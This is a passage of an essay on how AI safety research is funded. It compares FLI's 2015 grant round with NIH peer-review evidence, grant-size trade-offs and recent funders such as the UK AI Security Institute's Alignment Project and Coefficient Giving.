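Applicants were also unsure which subjects were eligible and whether they should negotiate overheads with their universities. After the awards, FLI had to issue its multi-year grants as a series of one-year grants, which made it harder for researchers to plan and hire. Open Philanthropy decided to ask people from the relevant field to check messages to applicants before they went out in future competitions.

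Open Philanthropy had difficulty judging the applications because FLI was both its partner and a candidate for its money. FLI polled the reviewers and gave Open Philanthropy an estimate of how many first-round proposals were high quality. When Open Philanthropy's staff read the proposals, they found significantly fewer very strong ones than they had expected.

### Do reviewers' scores predict good research?

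AI safety had too few grants in 2015 to test its reviewers statistically, but medical research has far more. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) ranks applications by percentile, and a lower number is better. In 2015 two economists compared these percentiles with the results of more than 130,000 grants that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008.

One study tested whether reviewers could learn anything from a proposal that they couldn't learn from the applicant's CV. It compared grants from the same year and field whose leaders had similar publications, experience, past funding and institutions. Grants with scores about ten points worse produced 7% fewer papers and 15% fewer citations. If a grant at the 5th percentile led to 100 citations, a similar one at the 15th would lead to about 85. Reviewers were even better at spotting exceptional work, as the same difference in score was associated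 with 22% fewer papers in the most-cited 0.1%.

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reached a much less favorable conclusion from the same data. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because NIH now rarely funds anything worse. Within that group, scores explained about 1% of the variation in citations. If you took one grant from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, and used their scores to guess which was which, you would be right only 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score of zero, 17% produced no citations.

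The two findings are compatible because even a small average difference is easy to detect in such a large sample, but results vary so much that a score is little help in predicting any single grant. Both studies cover only funded applications, so they can't show how well reviewers reject hopeless ones. Fang and colleagues accepted that reviewers can recognise serious flaws, and suggested that NIH use them to find the best fifth of applications, then choose among those at random or according to its priorities.

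Reviewers also disagree with one another. In a later experiment that copied NIH's procedure, 43 reviewers scored 25 applications. Two reviewers' scores for the same application were no closer together than two scores for different applications.

FLI's panel was probably most useful in cutting about 300 applications to the strongest quarter. The NIH evidence suggests that its choice of which half of those finalists to fund was much closer to chance. The panel arguably had a harder task than NIH reviewers, because AI safety had no settled methods or agreed measure of success. Citations would be a poor measure, since some of the grantees' most influential later work made AI more powerful without making it safer.

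### Freedom to fail

Funders can also back a person and let them decide what to study. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared two ways of funding life scientists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute appoints researchers for several years, tolerates early failure and lets them change direction. NIH grants usually pay for a defined project, and a scientist whose project fails may struggle to renew the grant.

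The study compared Hughes investigators with scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers, adjusting for remaining differences in their records. The Hughes investigators published 39% more papers than this group and 96% more in the most-cited 1%. They also had more failures, with 35% more papers that attracted fewer citations than anything they had published before their appointment.

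This is good evidence that secure, flexible funding can encourage ambitious research. It doesn't isolate the effect of freedom, because Hughes investigators also received generous budgets, and the institute may have noticed promise that didn't show in their publications. FLI's small grants offered much less security, since later instalments depended on progress. Open Philanthropy's five-year fellowships were closer to the Hughes model.

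### Many small grants or a few large ones?

If funders can't predict which good projects will succeed, they have a reason to support many. Suppose each project independently has a 5% chance of a major success. The chance that at least one of FLI's 37 projects succeeds is then 1 − 0.95³⁷, or 85%. With the same money, FLI could have made 12 grants about three times as large. If each still had a 5% chance, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%.

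This assumes that a larger grant is no more likely to succeed than a small one. The answer changes if size matters:

| Chance of success per grant | At least one success from 37 small grants | At least one success from 12 large grants |
|---|---|---|
| 5% for any size | 85% | 46% |
| 5% if small, 15% if large | 85% | 86% |
| 1% if small, 5% if large | 31% | 46% |

Large grants are as good per dollar as small ones if tripling the money roughly triples the chance of success. They are better if a project needs a minimum sum to achieve anything, such as the cost of a full-time researcher. For example, $50,000 can be enough for a survey but not for a laboratory.

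The calculation also assumes that projects fail for unrelated reasons. Suppose instead that all 37 rely on the same guess about how AI will develop, which has an even chance of being right. Each project has a 10% chance of success if the guess is right and no chance if it is wrong. Each still has a 5% chance overall, but the chance of at least one success falls from 85% to 49%. Supporting different approaches is therefore as important as making many grants, and FLI's round did this well.

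We can't tell from this round whether small or large grants work better, because its successes came from grants as small as Grace's and as large as the one to Bostrom's centre. The calculation also leaves out the work of reading, negotiating and monitoring each small grant.

### How funders choose now

The closest recent equivalent of the 2015 round is the Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute launched in July 2025 with other governments, charities and companies. According to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, it received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, with £27 million available. About one applicant in 13 succeeded, compared with one in eight in 2015, but 59% of the shortlisted applicants did, so fewer people wrote a full proposal without getting funded.

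The grants were also larger. If the whole £27 million went to these projects, they received an average of £450,000 each. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* gives a typical range of £50,000 to £1 million. The process it describes also avoids some of FLI's mistakes. Each shortlisted team had four weeks to improve its proposal with an expert's help, and a panel without that expert then assessed it.

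Other parts of the process look less promising. The published timetable left one week between the first-stage deadline and the shortlist announcement, very little time to compare 800 ideas. The five criteria covered the work's relevance, feasibility, novelty and practicality and the team's ability to deliver it, but not whether someone else would fund it. Payment normally comes monthly in arrears and depends on milestone reports, which gives researchers little freedom to fail. Each funder could also score applications by its own criteria, and the funders include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, which have a commercial interest in the subject, though there is no evidence that this affected the choices.

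When the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced the grants in February 2026, a second round was planned for that summer. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely. As in 2015, applicants who counted on another chance soon would have been disappointed.

In early 2025, Open Philanthropy, which later became Coefficient Giving, took a more directive approach. It set aside about $40 million for technical safety research, and its *Request for Proposals* listed 21 subjects. Eight were marked as favourites, including tests of whether a model only pretends to share its developers' goals. Three others had to meet a higher bar, including entirely new plans for aligning superintelligence, the kind of ambitious bet that MIRI once represented. Applicants began by submitting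 300 words and could expect an answer within two weeks. Grants would usually range from $50,000 to $5 million, so teams that needed large budgets had less reason not to apply than in 2015.

According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), the call helped Open Philanthropy increase its spending on technical AI safety from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, when it made over 200 grants. A list of subjects helps a funder move quickly and makes it harder for applicants to pass off unrelated work as safety research, but it can also exclude good ideas the funder hasn't thought of. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that its list favoured subjects its evaluators already knew, and it accepted some proposals on other topics.

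Many of Coefficient Giving's most important grantees did not look important at first, so it has reason to be modest about its foresight. In 2019 it gave $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. The first class had five fellows, and the programme had no permanent full-time staff. MATS now trains around 100 people at a time and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Coefficient Giving's chief executive discloses that his wife works at MATS.

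A field with several independent funders is less exposed to any one funder's blind spots. By the rough estimates in the *AI safety funder bulletin*, Coefficient Giving gave about $400 million to AI safety in 2025, mostly through grants it sought out itself. The next largest funder listed gave $60 million. Manifund, a platform where individuals decide what to fund, made 234 grants totaling about $6 million, an average of roughly $26,000 each.

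These funders are not all independent of one another. FAR.AI, a safety research group, pays for its grants with $12 million from Open Philanthropy. According to its *Grantmaking* page, it can currently consider only researchers nominated by established experts, because it has too few people to evaluate open applications. Nominations save time but favour people the experts already know, whereas FLI's open competition was meant to reach others as well.
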